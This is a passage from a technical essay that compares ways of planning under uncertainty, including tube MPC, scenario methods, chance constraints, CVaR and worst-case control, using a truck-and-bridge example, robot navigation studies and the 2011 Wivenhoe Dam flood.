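Tube MPC can handle the earlier example of the reservoir with a town below the dam. The flood exceeds the mean inflow by 999 millimetres and the wall stands 990 millimetres above the target, so the planned level must be at least 9 millimetres below the target. The keeper therefore releases 10 millimetres. Planning with a single forecast and a margin gives the right precaution here because the engineer included the flood in the bound.

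If the engineer had set the bound at 500 millimetres, perhaps because no recent inflow had been larger, the keeper would have kept releasing half a millimetre. Like a pessimistic forecast, the bound also does not reflect probability. At the bridge, the planner takes the detour if the bound includes the flood and crosses if it doesn't, however likely the flood is.

Large disturbance bounds can restrict a plan heavily or make it impossible. In a numerical example from Raković and Mayne, each of two state variables receives a disturbance of up to 0.5 at every step. The tube takes up half the room between the target and each state limit, and the corrections can use about 37 per cent of the available control. If the disturbances were more than twice as large, the same tube design would break the limits even with the nominal system at its target. If an engineer enlarges the bound to cover a rare,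 enormous shock, there may be no plan that satisfies the tightened limits.

Recent papers specify what their guarantees cover. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) balances a two-wheeled robot, with a guarantee that covers errors in the control input of up to 0.075 volts but not 0.1 volts. *Quantile-Based Command-Reserve MPC for Current-Command Gimbal Pointing* (2026), on aiming a pivoting mount, proves its tube result only on the assumption that the error model is complete. A sensor error outside that model would need an additional margin. The paper adds that replanning changes the nominal path, so a guarantee for the old plan doesn't cover the whole new path or prove that the next planning problem has a solution.

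### Margins tuned in simulation

Warren Powell, an operations researcher at Princeton, has argued with several co-authors that planners should set their margins by experiment. An engineer adds adjustable numbers to a single-forecast planner, such as a minimum reserve or a discount on the forecast of wind power. A simulator then runs the planner through many random futures, and a search algorithm adjusts the numbers to minimize the average cost. The planner runs as quickly as before, because the slow work of dealing with uncertainty is done beforehand in the simulator.

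Powell mainly criticizes *stochastic programming*, which plans over a set of sampled futures. Its usual two-stage form chooses one action now and then assumes that the whole future becomes known, so it underestimates the uncertainty the planner will face later. The number of sampled futures must also be small enough for the problem to be solved in time. *Reinforcement Learning via Parametric Cost Function Approximation for Multistage Stochastic Programming* (Ghadimi, Perkins and Powell, 2020) points out that a stochastic program holds a reserve only when one of its scenarios requires it. If the only generator failure in the sample happens at 5 p.m., the program keeps no reserve for a failure at noon. An engineer who knows that a generator can fail at any hour can require a reserve all day and tune its size.

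Powell and Ghadimi tested the method on a battery that stores energy from a wind farm and the grid. Their planner multiplied each forecast of wind and demand by a coefficient that depended on how far ahead the forecast was. With every coefficient equal to 1, this is ordinary certainty-equivalent planning. Tuning the coefficients improved performance by 20 to 50 per cent in most runs, and the tuned planner needed no extra computation in use.

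That is a large gain, but it is a gain over the untuned planner, not over a stochastic program. Powell and Ghadimi say they believe a tuned planner may do better than a two-stage stochastic program, and they argue that no available alternative is guaranteed to beat the tuned planner on their battery problem. The test also contained no catastrophe. The simulated forecast errors followed a normal distribution, which makes extreme errors very rare, and the planner could always buy more power from the grid.

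The engineer could add a surcharge to the planned cost of crossing the bridge. Any surcharge above 30 dollars makes the planner take the detour, and a search will find one that large if the simulation is long enough and includes floods at the right rate. But if the engineer simulates only 1,000 crossings, there is a 37 per cent chance that no bridge collapses, in which case the search will return a surcharge of zero. A million simulated crossings would almost eliminate this risk. The engineer can run them overnight, which is an advantage over sampling a few futures at every decision, when the planner has only seconds.

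Longer simulations don't help if the simulator is wrong. If it produces one flood in 10,000 days when the true rate is one in 1,000, crossing appears to cost 20 dollars and the surcharge stays at zero. If it produces rain and traffic but no floods, no amount of tuning will make the planner account for flood risk. An engineer who worries about bridges may still choose to add a surcharge without any evidence from the simulator, but a search for the lowest simulated cost would remove it.

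Powell and Ghadimi acknowledge that many settings have no simulator, or none that people would trust, and suggest research on tuning in the field instead. Field tuning is poorly suited to rare disasters, because the planner would have to lose trucks to learn the right surcharge. Ghadimi and colleagues note that even with a perfect simulator, the tuned planner can be optimal only if some setting of its adjustable numbers gives the optimal policy. A planner with a single fixed surcharge doesn't meet this condition, because wet weeks need a different surcharge from dry ones.

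### Many plans with the same first step

*Multi-forecast MPC* gives the planner a set of scenarios, each describing one possible future. The planner makes a separate plan for each scenario, but all the plans must begin with the same action, since the planner has to act before it knows which future it is in. It takes that first action, observes the result and starts again with new scenarios. If $F^i(u)$ is the lowest possible cost in scenario $i$ after starting with action $u$, and $w^i$ is the weight of that scenario, the planner solves

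$$\min_{u}\ \sum_{i=1}^{S} w^i F^i(u)$$

With one scenario, this is ordinary MPC. At the bridge, two scenarios are enough. If the dry day has a weight of 0.999 and the flood 0.001, the planner puts the cost of crossing at 110 dollars and takes the detour.

Shen and Boyd (2021), in *Incremental Proximal Multi-Forecast Model Predictive Control*, tested the method on a battery that buys and sells electricity. The battery takes five hours to fill or empty, and the buying price exceeds the selling price by about 15 per cent of the market price. The planner is given the current price and uses forecasts of prices for the next 23 hours. Shen and Boyd fitted their forecasting model to almost five years of prices from PJM, a grid operator in the United States, and tested the planner on the following eight weeks. The forecasts were typically wrong by about 35 per cent.

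The planner made an average profit of about 38.8 dollars an hour with one forecast and about 41.5 dollars, or 7 per cent more, with 640 random scenarios. It did about as well with 320 scenarios as with 640. A trader who knew every price in advance would have made 62.3 dollars, although no real planner could match that.

Each decision took 1.69 seconds with 640 scenarios, compared with 0.025 seconds for one forecast. Shen and Boyd's own contribution is a faster approximate method that handles 20 scenarios at a time and slightly adjusts the shared first action after each batch. They say they are not arguing that multi-forecast MPC is a good policy.

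These results are good evidence about ordinary price swings. They are much weaker evidence about disasters, because a mistaken forecast could reduce the owner's profit but couldn't destroy the battery. The finding that 320 scenarios did as well as 640 also doesn't show how many scenarios the bridge requires.

After the shared first action, the method plans for each scenario as if the planner knew which one it was in. For a planner choosing from a short list of first actions, this is the same calculation as hindsight optimisation, and it leads to the same mistake at the fork with two bridges.

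### A flood that nobody drew

Random scenarios can easily omit a rare event. If a flood has a probability of one in a thousand, the chance that $S$ independent scenarios contain no flood is $0.999^S$. This chance is about 90 per cent for 100 scenarios and 53 per cent for 640.

Suppose the truck's planner draws 100 new scenarios for every trip and weights them equally. If none contains a flood, it crosses. If one does, the planner estimates the chance of a flood at 1 per cent and the expected cost of crossing at 1,010 dollars, so it takes the detour. Its decision therefore depends on which scenarios it happens to draw, even though the river is equally dangerous on every trip.

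| Random scenarios per trip | Chance that none contains a flood | True average cost of a trip (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 110 |
| 100 | 90% | 103 |
| 640 | 53% | 77 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 43 |
| Always takes the detour | – | 40 |

Even 3,000 scenarios would be far too few for a flood with a one-in-a-million chance. If such a flood caused a billion-dollar loss, crossing would cost 1,010 dollars on average, but a planner with 3,000 scenarios would still cross on 99.7 per cent of trips.

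*Importance sampling*, the remedy suggested earlier for hindsight optimisation, solves this problem if the planner knows which outcomes to look for. Since it draws those outcomes more often than they really occur, it has to reduce their weights to compensate. Suppose the planner draws a flood half the time. Each flood scenario should then count for 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of an ordinary one, and each dry scenario for 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. In a set of 100 scenarios with 50 floods, the estimated cost of crossing is

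$$\frac{50\times0.002\times100{,}010+50\times1.998\times10}{100}=110$$

The number of floods in the set varies, but about 96 per cent of the time it is between 40 and 60, which puts the estimate between 92 and 128 dollars. The planner would choose the bridge only if the set contained fewer than 12 floods, which practically never happens. With the same 100 scenarios, the planner now takes the detour on essentially every trip instead of one in ten.

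The weights still come from the model, so if the model's probability of a flood is one in 100,000, importance sampling will very reliably estimate the cost of crossing at about 11 dollars. In a long plan, the engineer may also not know which combinations of events to draw more often, such as a pump failing during a storm while the spare is under repair.

People can also write scenarios by hand. Shen and Boyd mention this option alongside importance sampling, though their test used neither. An engineer who has seen a bridge collapse can add a collapse to the list even if the forecasting model doesn't include one. This method can therefore add some missing outcomes as well as dropped ones, but not a disaster that nobody involved has thought of.

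A scenario written by hand also needs a weight. If the engineer adds one flood to 99 dry days and weights all 100 equally, the planner treats the daily chance of a flood as one in 100. It would take the detour even if the true chance were one in a million. If the engineer gives the flood a weight of one in 100,000 because it seems far-fetched, the planner crosses. For a disaster without a record, that weight may be little more than a guess, but other people can see the number and dispute it.

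### A limit on the probability of failure

A *chance constraint* requires the probability of a stated failure to stay below a set limit $\varepsilon$:

$$P(\text{failure})\le\varepsilon$$

The planner then minimises its ordinary objective among the plans that meet this requirement. *Scenario Optimization for MPC* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2019) presents the method as less conservative than protecting against every possible disturbance. The method also works when disturbances have no upper bound, as with normally distributed noise, where there may be no plan that is safe against all of them.

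In the bridge example, the failure is a collapse, and the ordinary cost excludes the resulting loss. A limit of 1 per cent allows the planner to cross, because the chance of a collapse is only 0.1 per cent, and it does so because crossing is cheaper. It makes the same choice whether a collapse loses a thousand dollars or a billion, because the constraint limits only the probability of failure. The limit would permit the crossing even if the bridge collapsed once in a hundred trips, at an average cost of 1,010 dollars a trip.

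With a limit of 0.05 per cent, the truck would go around. The limit that minimises average cost is the break-even chance of 0.03 per cent, which falls as the loss from a collapse grows. Whoever sets the limit must therefore first weigh how severe the failure would be, as with a percentile forecast. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages the cost of the worst outcomes, takes severity into account directly.

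Supporters of chance constraints recommend them only for some kinds of failure. Campi and colleagues consider occasional violations tolerable when they do little damage, such as when a power line briefly exceeds its load capacity or a patient's blood glucose is high for a short time. They accept that an engineer may not be willing to allow any violations that could severely damage equipment or cause an important malfunction, and a bridge collapse clearly belongs in this category.

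Chance constraints are also hard to compute, so Campi and colleagues replace the limit with a set of random scenarios and require the plan to avoid failure in all of them. For convex problems, they show how many scenarios are enough. If the plan has $d$ adjustable numbers and $\beta$ is the acceptable chance of drawing an unrepresentative set, the planner needs

$$N=\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta}+d\right)$$

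Suppose the reservoir keeper has one number to choose, tonight's release, and sets $\beta$ at one in ten million. A 1 per cent limit then requires about 3,400 scenarios. A limit of 0.05 per cent, strict enough to rule out overflowing in a one-in-a-thousand flood, requires about 68,000. A 20-step plan with a full set of correction rules can have 210 adjustable numbers, even with only one control and one disturbance. That plan would need about 45,000 scenarios for the looser limit and 900,000 for the stricter one.

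The formula holds for any probability distribution, but the scenarios must be drawn from the true distribution. If the keeper's weather model produces too few floods, the guarantee applies only to the model's weather.

The sampled version can be more cautious than the limit requires. A sample of 3,400 scenarios has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one flood, in which case the keeper must release 10 millimetres, although a 1 per cent limit would have allowed a release of half a millimetre. Campi and colleagues let the planner reduce this extra caution with an algorithm that discards scenarios one by one, each time removing the one that lowers the planned cost most. Discarding scenarios weakens the guarantee or requires a larger sample. For a reservoir whose floods vary in height, the algorithm would discard the highest floods first. This is reasonable if an overflow would only wet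 a footpath, but not if it would drown a town, because the highest floods are then the scenarios that the keeper most needs to plan for.

Replanning can weaken the limit further. Suppose a route has 20 bridges, each with its own detour and a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapse, and the planner must keep the risk for the rest of the route below 1 per cent. It can plan to cross ten bridges, at a total risk of 0.996 per cent, and go around the others. If the truck crosses the first bridge safely, the planner replans with the full 1 per cent available and can include the next ten bridges. If this continues, the truck may cross all 20, at a total risk of nearly 2 per cent, although every plan met the limit. An engineer can prevent this by subtracting the risk already taken from the limit for the rest of the trip.

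## Planning for bad outcomes

An expected-cost planner treats the risk of a collapse like a toll of 100 dollars on each crossing. It accounts for the size of the loss, which a chance constraint does not, but it gives the disaster no extra weight beyond its expected cost.

When the detour cost 40 dollars, counting the cost of a collapse was enough to keep the truck off the bridge. Suppose roadworks raise the cost of the detour to 200 dollars. Crossing costs 110 dollars on average, so an expected-cost planner crosses, which is right by its own standard. An owner who still prefers the detour is willing to pay 90 dollars more per trip than crossing costs on average, and is in effect treating a collapse as if it cost 190,000 dollars instead of 100,000.

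Whether that is reasonable depends on the owner. A firm that makes 100,000 crossings a year over independent bridges will pay close to the average cost. If the 100,000 dollars covers everything a collapse destroys, always taking the detour would waste about 9 million dollars of the firm's money a year. A firm with one truck and no savings may not survive its first collapse, so an average over thousands of trips it will never make is of little use to it.

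### Averaging the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over a stated worst fraction of outcomes. Take the worst 5 per cent of crossings. Collapses fill 0.1 percentage points of that 5 and cost 100,010 dollars each, including the ordinary cost of the trip. Uneventful crossings at 10 dollars fill the other 4.9 points:

$$\frac{0.001\times100{,}010+0.049\times10}{0.05}=2{,}010$$

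The detour costs 200 dollars in every case, so its CVaR is 200 and the planner takes it.

Han and Zhu (2026), in *RCSP*, a paper on robot navigation, give the standard formula for a cost $C$ and a worst fraction $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\eta}\left(\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(C-\eta,\,0)\right]\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is a threshold, and the formula penalizes only costs above it. For the bridge, the best threshold is 10 dollars. A collapse has probability 0.001 and costs 100,000 dollars more than the threshold, so the expected excess is 100 dollars. Dividing this by 0.05 gives 2,000 dollars, and adding the threshold gives 2,010 dollars again.

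Using the worst 5 per cent of outcomes multiplies the weight of a collapse by 20. When the worst fraction $\alpha$ is 100 per cent, CVaR is the average cost of 110 dollars, and when $\alpha$ is 0.1 per cent or less, it is the full 100,010 dollars. Between those values, the CVaR of a crossing is $10+100/\alpha$ dollars, so the planner takes the 200-dollar detour if $\alpha$ is below about 53 per cent. If the detour cost 3,000 dollars, the planner would take it only if $\alpha$ were below about 3.3 per cent.

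Within the worst fraction, however, CVaR is an ordinary average. A second bridge that collapses once in 10,000 crossings and costs a million dollars when it does would have the same CVaR at 5 per cent as the first, 2,010 dollars. An owner who could absorb a loss of 100,000 dollars but not a million would need to use a much smaller fraction to tell the two bridges apart.

CVaR also can't account for a disaster that is missing from the planner's samples. In 100 random scenarios with no flood, the worst five crossings cost an average of 10 dollars, but a single flood among the 100 raises that average to 20,010 dollars.

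Replanning can make a CVaR planner reverse its decision even when nothing unexpected happens. Suppose the bridge can collapse only in rain, which falls on 5 per cent of days, and then does so in 1 of 50 crossings. The detour now costs 3,000 dollars. The evening before, the worst 5 per cent of outcomes are the rainy days, when crossing costs 2,010 dollars on average, so the planner decides to cross even if it rains. In the morning it rains, and the planner recalculates using the worst 5 per cent of outcomes on rainy days alone. Crossing costs an average of 40,010 dollars in those outcomes, so the planner takes the detour. The decision changes because replanning applies the same 5 per cent to a smaller set of possible futures.

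### An exponential penalty

Another way to give large losses extra weight is to average an exponential function of the cost instead of the cost itself. The *exponential cost criterion* is

$$J_\gamma=\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\gamma C}\right]$$

The risk parameter $\gamma$ sets the strength of the aversion to large losses. The logarithm converts the result back into dollars, so $J_\gamma$ is a certainty equivalent in the decision-theory sense. For the bridge,

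$$J_\gamma=10+\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\left(0.999+0.001\,e^{100{,}000\gamma}\right)$$

The choice depends sharply on $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is 0.00001, a crossing is as bad as a certain cost of 182 dollars, so the truck crosses. When $\gamma$ is 0.0001, the equivalent cost is about 31,400 dollars, and the planner would pay for almost any detour.

| Risk parameter $\gamma$ | Value of crossing (dollars) | Average plus $\gamma/2$ times the variance (dollars) | Choice if the detour costs 200 |
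|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 110 | 110 | Cross |
| 0.00001 | 182 | 160 | Cross |
| 0.00002 | 328 | 210 | Detour |
| 0.00005 | 2,760 | 360 | Detour |
| 0.0001 | 31,400 | 610 | Detour |

The answer switches at a $\gamma$ of about 0.0000117, so an owner who sets the parameter 20 per cent higher than 0.00001 gets the opposite answer. Few people could say which of the two values describes them. They could more easily state the largest certain bill they would accept in place of the gamble, and $\gamma$ can then be calculated from that amount using the formula.

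For small $\gamma$, the criterion is close to the average cost plus $\gamma/2$ times the variance. The third column shows this approximation, which is tolerable at the top of the table but fifty times too small at the bottom. A correction that uses only the variance gives far too little weight to a rare, large loss, as with Kimball's premium for savers.

Unlike CVaR at 5 per cent, the exponential criterion distinguishes the two bridges with the same average loss. At a $\gamma$ of 0.00001, the bridge with a one-in-10,000 chance of losing a million dollars scores about 116,000 dollars, compared with 182 for the original bridge. The criterion can also be very insensitive to probability. At a $\gamma$ of 0.0001, a planner would pay 200 dollars to avoid the original bridge even if it collapsed only once in a million crossings, which would make the average cost of crossing 10.10 dollars.

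### Changing the cost function

Boyd recommends the exponential to his students during an example with three state variables and two controls, each restricted to between −0.5 and 0.5, over 50 steps. In simulation, MPC with a forecast of no disturbance had an average cost of 224, while clipping the best unrestricted action to the permitted range averaged 275. But some MPC runs had very high costs, so he advises anyone who dislikes large losses to change the cost function.

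Boyd then asks the class how to change it. One student suggests the standard deviation, but he wants something that puts more weight on large costs than on small ones. He rejects the Huber penalty because it grows only linearly for large errors, so it would discourage them less. A barrier, meaning a penalty that becomes infinite at some limit, also fails. The noise in the example is Gaussian, so there is always some chance that a shock will carry the state past the limit, which makes the average cost of every policy infinite. The exponential penalises large costs heavily but remains finite for each outcome.

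Boyd correctly separates complaints about the goal from complaints about the method. An expected-cost planner that crosses because the average cost is 110 dollars rather than 200 has done what its owner asked. But a certainty-equivalent planner may not be minimising the average cost, and a new cost function does not fix that. Boyd says that changing the code would be very fast, since it only means replacing the expression to be minimised, but his new expression includes an essential average over the noise. If the planner takes the exponential of the total cost under a single forecast, its plan stays the same, because the lowest-cost plan also has the smallest exponential. If the forecast is that the bridge holds, the truck crosses for every positive $\gamma$, because $e^{10\gamma}$ is less than $e^{200\gamma}$.

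Applying the exponential to each step's cost separately would change some plans, but only to avoid large costs already in the forecast. So an owner who dislikes rare losses usually needs both a different cost function and a planner that considers more than one outcome.

### One forecast for a risk-averse planner

In linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, a planner with an exponential criterion can still plan on a single forecast, provided that forecast is worse than the mean. This is called *risk-sensitive certainty equivalence*. In *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"* (2004), Hansen and Sargent trace the idea to Jacobson's 1973 work and credit Whittle with developing it.

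The earlier reservoir shows how it works. The keeper pays $C=u^2+(x+u+w)^2$, where $x$ is the level above the target, $u$ the change the keeper makes and $w$ the overnight inflow. Let the inflow be Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Working out the average of the exponential gives

$$J_\gamma=u^2+\frac{(x+u+m)^2}{1-2\gamma\sigma^2}+\text{a constant}$$

In Simon and Theil's theorem the variance only added a constant. Here it also increases the weight on tomorrow's deviation, so the keeper releases more:

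$$u=-\frac{x+m}{2(1-\gamma\sigma^2)}$$

The ordinary rule, $u=-(x+\hat w)/2$, gives the same release if the keeper replaces the mean inflow with the forecast

$$\hat w=m+\frac{\gamma\sigma^2}{1-\gamma\sigma^2}\,(x+m)$$

Suppose the water is 10 millimetres above the target and the inflow averages zero with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres. An ordinary keeper releases 5 millimetres. A keeper with $\gamma=0.0025$ plans for an inflow of 3.3 millimetres and releases 6.7. With $\gamma=0.004$, the keeper plans for 6.7 millimetres and releases 8.3. If the water were below the target, a keeper using the same formula would plan for a drier night than average.

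At $\gamma=0.005$ the term $1-2\gamma\sigma^2$ reaches zero, and the criterion is infinite for every possible release, so it can't rank them. The probability of a large Gaussian shock falls quickly with its size, but once $\gamma$ reaches 0.005, the exponential of the squared deviation rises at least as fast as that probability falls. The failure comes with little warning, since a slightly less risk-averse keeper, with $\gamma=0.0049$, still gets a sensible answer, a release of 9.8 millimetres.

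The result also depends on Gaussian noise, which makes it a poor guide to rare floods. The earlier reservoir that floods once in a thousand nights has a mean inflow of 1 millimetre and a variance of 999. If its keeper starts at the target, puts those two numbers into the formula and sets $\gamma$ at 0.0001, the release rises from 0.5 to 0.56 millimetres, which is far too little for this flood. A Gaussian inflow with that variance would practically never reach 1,000 millimetres, because the flood is more than 31 standard deviations from the mean. Applying the same criterion to the real distribution gives a release of about 454 millimetres, because the exponential of a squared deviation penalises the flood far too severely. That release would leave the reservoir 454 millimetres too low on 999 nights in a thousand.

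### Distrusting the model

Hansen and Sargent reach the same tilted forecast with a planner that suspects its model is slightly wrong, but has no special dislike of large losses. The planner wants a rule that works reasonably well for every model close to its own.

To find such a rule, the planner imagines an opponent who can shift the average of each shock. The opponent chooses the shifts that do the most harm but pays a penalty proportional to their squares, which keeps the imagined model near the original. A parameter $\theta$ sets the size of the penalty. If $\theta$ is very large, the opponent hardly moves anything and the planner behaves as if it trusted its model. For the reservoir, the game is

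$$\min_u\max_w\left[u^2+(x+u+w)^2-\frac{(w-m)^2}{2\gamma\sigma^2}\right]$$

Solving it gives exactly the same inflow $\hat w$ as for the risk-averse keeper. According to QuantEcon, this equivalence holds for all linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian shocks, and more distrust corresponds to more risk aversion. Someone watching the keeper's releases could not tell whether the keeper feared large losses or doubted the weather model.

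The planning procedure still has two steps. The planner first works out what it would do if it knew the future, and this step is identical to Simon and Theil's. It then replaces the unknown values with forecasts from the distorted model. An engineer could therefore keep the same optimiser and change only the forecasts.

However, forecasting and choosing an action are less independent than before. The opponent looks for the shifts that hurt this planner, so the forecast depends on the planner's costs and current position. A reservoir keeper needs a wet forecast when the reservoir is full and a dry one when it is empty, so a river authority could not issue a single tilted forecast for everyone. The rule for action also depends on the amount of noise, unlike in the ordinary theorem.

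QuantEcon applies the method to household saving. Kimball showed that a saver with quadratic utility who trusts the model saves no more when income becomes riskier. A robust saver, who distrusts the model, has a reason to save more because the distorted model predicts lower income. In a version fitted to postwar American data, a robust saver with a discount factor of 0.9971 behaves like a more patient, trusting saver with a discount factor of about 0.9995, although the two would imply different asset prices.

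This kind of caution suits models that are somewhat wrong. The opponent can shift the mean of a shock, but cannot introduce a wall that overflows or an event that has zero probability in the model.

### Planning for the worst case

*Worst-case planning* ignores probabilities within a stated set of possibilities $W$ and chooses the action whose worst result is least bad:

$$\min_u\max_{w\in W}C(u,w)$$

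If the set includes a collapse, crossing could cost as much as 100,010 dollars, so the planner takes the 200-dollar detour. It would do so however unlikely the collapse was, just as it would with a pessimistic forecast. CVaR also leads to the detour when the worst fraction is small enough, and the exponential criterion does when $\gamma$ is large enough.

Engineers often regard planning for every case in a set of possibilities as the safest approach. Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007), in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*, object that someone has to choose the set, and that it usually leaves cases out. For example, a common linear model of a draining tank contains a coefficient that depends on the height of the liquid and can take any positive value, so no bounded range covers every height. They also prove that whenever a standard linear controller keeps a system stable for a bounded range of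 parameters, some parameter value outside the range makes the system unstable.

A worst-case design makes no attempt to perform well outside its set. It may therefore do worse there than a design that accepts a small risk inside the set, and the total risk can be higher. To measure this, Chen and colleagues compare two controllers for a simple system,

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=px+qu$$

where $p$ is the system's own tendency to grow or shrink and $q$ is the strength of the control. Neither is known exactly. Both follow normal distributions, $p$ with mean −10 and standard deviation 10, and $q$ with mean 20 and standard deviation 5. The designer plans for values of $p$ and $q$ within 17 of their means.

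With controller A, which reacts with a lag, the system is stable if $p$ is below both 10 and $3q$. This holds everywhere in the planned range, where $p$ is at most 7 and $q$ is at least 3. With controller B, which reacts at once, the system is stable if $p$ is below $2q$. This condition fails in one corner of the range, about 0.02 per cent of it, so a designer who plans for the worst case chooses A.

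But the planned range contains only 91 per cent of the probability. Controller A always fails when $p$ exceeds 10, which is outside that range and happens about 2.3 per cent of the time. Controller B can handle a larger $p$ if the control is strong enough, and fails only about 0.02 per cent of the time. Controller A, the worst-case choice, is therefore 112 times as likely to be unstable. In a second example, where the planned range contains 99 per cent of the probability, the worst-case choice is about 22,000 times as likely to be unstable.

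These examples prove that a controller with a guarantee over a set can have a higher total risk than one without it. They are weaker support for the paper's claim that this is "not uncommon". In the first example, A is stable for deviations of up to 17.5 and B for deviations of up to 16.7. The designer's limit of 17 admits only A, but a limit of 16 would have admitted both. The calculation also assumes the normal distributions are exactly right. If the engineer doesn't know the probabilities, B's advantage is uncertain too.

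The same thing can happen to the truck. Suppose the planner's set includes a bridge collapse but not landslides, and that a landslide hits the detour once in 100 trips and does as much damage as a collapse. The worst-case planner pays 200 dollars to take the more dangerous road. An expected-cost planner, which also doesn't account for landslides, crosses the bridge because its expected cost is 110 dollars, less than the detour's 200. It is safer here only by luck, but the example shows that extra caution about the dangers in the set can increase exposure to others.

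### Robots among moving obstacles

Two papers from 2026 tested tail-risk planning on mobile robots. Both deal with a mistake a robot can make well before a collision. The robot enters a gap that is clear at the time, then a moving obstacle closes the gap and leaves it no safe way out.

Han and Zhu's planner uses several simple models of how nearby obstacles move, such as standing still, yielding or moving aggressively. It gives more weight to the models that have recently predicted well, then uses them to sample how the obstacles might move over a short period. For each possible velocity, it calculates the robot's average progress and subtracts a multiple of the CVaR of the danger, which rises as the robot comes closer to an obstacle. A separate safety filter checks the chosen velocity and can replace it.

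Han and Zhu say they chose CVaR for two reasons. Averaging the danger can hide a few bad futures among many good ones. If the planner uses only the worst sample, a single odd prediction may make it stop or take a long detour.

In 60 simulated runs through bottlenecks, the full planner always reached the goal without a collision. When the planner used the average danger instead of CVaR, with the same safety filter, the robot succeeded in 59 of 60 runs. A difference of one run is too small to establish that CVaR helped. The safety filter mattered far more, since CVaR planning without it succeeded in only 18 per cent of runs. Simplified versions of three common navigation methods never reached the goal. But planning with sampled futures was slow. The full planner took 536 milliseconds per decision, compared with 21 for one of the simplified methods.

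Ordinary planners did better on DynaBARN, a public benchmark that Han and Zhu had not designed around their own problem. By the benchmark's own measure, its standard, well-tuned versions of the dynamic window approach (DWA) and the timed elastic band (TEB) succeeded in 96.7 and 93.3 per cent of runs, compared with 80 per cent for the full CVaR planner. But the CVaR planner finished within 45 centimetres of the goal in every run, while DWA did so in only 30 per cent, so the ranking depends partly on how success is defined. In another test, where the robot could see most of what mattered, it succeeded in 95 per cent of runs and collided in the rest, whether or not its safety filter used CVaR.

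The second paper looks at forecasts whose errors change over time. Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation*, start with a safety filter that treats the forecast of each obstacle's position as exact. They then add three features:

- CVaR, which makes the filter consider the worst 5 to 30 per cent of sampled outcomes for the next step.
- Recalibration, which compares recent forecasts with what happened and widens the safety margin if the errors have grown.
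- A risk monitor, which adds up the tail risk along the whole planned path. If the total is too high, the robot slows down, waits or takes a different path.

The simulations included 100 trials in a crowd of 30 obstacles and 100 in a corridor with 12. Along the corridor, the forecast errors changed from small and regular to occasionally large. The table gives the percentages of trials that succeeded and that ended in a collision. The rest ran out of time.

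| Method | Crowd: success / collision | Corridor: success / collision |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that trusts the forecast | 19 / 81 | 3 / 97 |
| With CVaR only | 76 / 24 | 4 / 96 |
| With recalibration only | 71 / 20 | 58 / 37 |
| With both | 96 / 4 | 79 / 12 |
| With both and the risk monitor | 97 / 3 | 86 / 2 |
| TEB | 85 / 15 | 66 / 34 |

In the crowd, CVaR greatly improved the filter. In the corridor, it did almost nothing until recalibration corrected the error estimates it used. TEB did far better there than CVaR alone. A planner that concentrates on the worst 5 per cent of a distribution gains little if the distribution is wrong. CVaR helps with dropped outcomes, but misjudged outcomes also require better estimates.

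The risk monitor reduced collisions because of when it replanned. A version that replanned almost as often, but on a fixed schedule, collided in 9 per cent of corridor runs, compared with 2 per cent for the monitor. The monitor's caution also made successful runs about 16 per cent longer than TEB's and caused 12 per cent of its corridor runs to time out, while none of TEB's did. In a smaller test with a planning horizon of 12 steps instead of the usual 6, the robot had no collisions in ten runs but timed out in four.

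Suganda and Hu also ran tests on a physical robot, using virtual obstacles so that they could repeat the same conditions. The full method reached the goal in nine of ten runs and collided in the other, while the filter that treated the forecast as correct collided in all ten. The obstacles avoided one another but, unlike people in a real crowd, never reacted to the robot.

The dangers in both papers were common enough that many of the runs encountered them. Zero collisions in 60 runs is still compatible with a true collision rate of nearly 5 per cent. The simulated planner in the second paper normally estimated CVaR from 16 samples, and more than 98 per cent of such sets would not include an event with a probability of one in a thousand.

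## Evidence from dams, aircraft, power grids and economic models

It is hard to tell how much of a disaster the planning method caused. Researchers can send a robot past the same obstacles again with a different planner, but they cannot rerun a real flood. The people in charge also follow rules and sometimes override their own forecasts. Records from a flood in Australia and from a European study of aircraft collision alarms are detailed enough for researchers to attempt an estimate.

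### Wivenhoe Dam

Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane, stores drinking water and holds back floods. These purposes conflict because only empty space in the reservoir can absorb a flood. In January 2011 torrential rain filled the dam, and its engineers released a large amount of water to stop it overtopping. That water joined high flows from tributaries downstream and flooded large parts of Brisbane and Ipswich. Some 6,500 people then sued in a class action, arguing that the engineers should have made room by releasing water days earlier.

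The NSW Court of Appeal's *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021) sets out what the engineers knew and did. Their manual gave them three aims, in rising order of priority: to keep bridges below the dam open, to keep the cities dry, and to keep the dam from failing. The lake is full for water supply at 67 metres. If the engineers expected it to rise above 68.5 metres, the cities took priority over the bridges, and if they expected it to rise above 74 metres, the dam took priority over both. Flows of more than 4,000 cubic metres a second at Moggill, just upstream of the urban areas, would start to flood homes and businesses.

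On 8 January and for most of 9 January, the engineers held releases to about 1,200 or 1,300 cubic metres a second to keep two bridges open. According to the court, they could either release more water, which would certainly submerge the bridges but reduce the risk to the cities, or keep the bridges open and accept a higher risk. The truck driver in the bridge example also chooses between a certain small loss and a possible large one.

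The plaintiff alleged that the engineers based releases on the rain already on the ground and effectively ignored forecasts of more. That would be a certainty-equivalent plan with future rain set to zero. Expert witnesses later estimated how much water was on its way to the dam, with and without the rain forecast for the next four days. The table shows the figures that the trial judge preferred or accepted as reasonable. A megalitre is a million litres.

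| Date in January 2011 | Inflow from rain already fallen (megalitres) | Inflow including the four-day forecast (megalitres) | Release at 11 a.m. (cubic metres a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 155,000 | 547,000 | 50 |
| 8 | 168,000 | 935,000 | 1,085 |
| 9 | 79,000 | 782,000 | 1,332 |
| 10 | 615,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,044 |

On 8 January, counting the forecast rain made the expected inflow more than five times as large.

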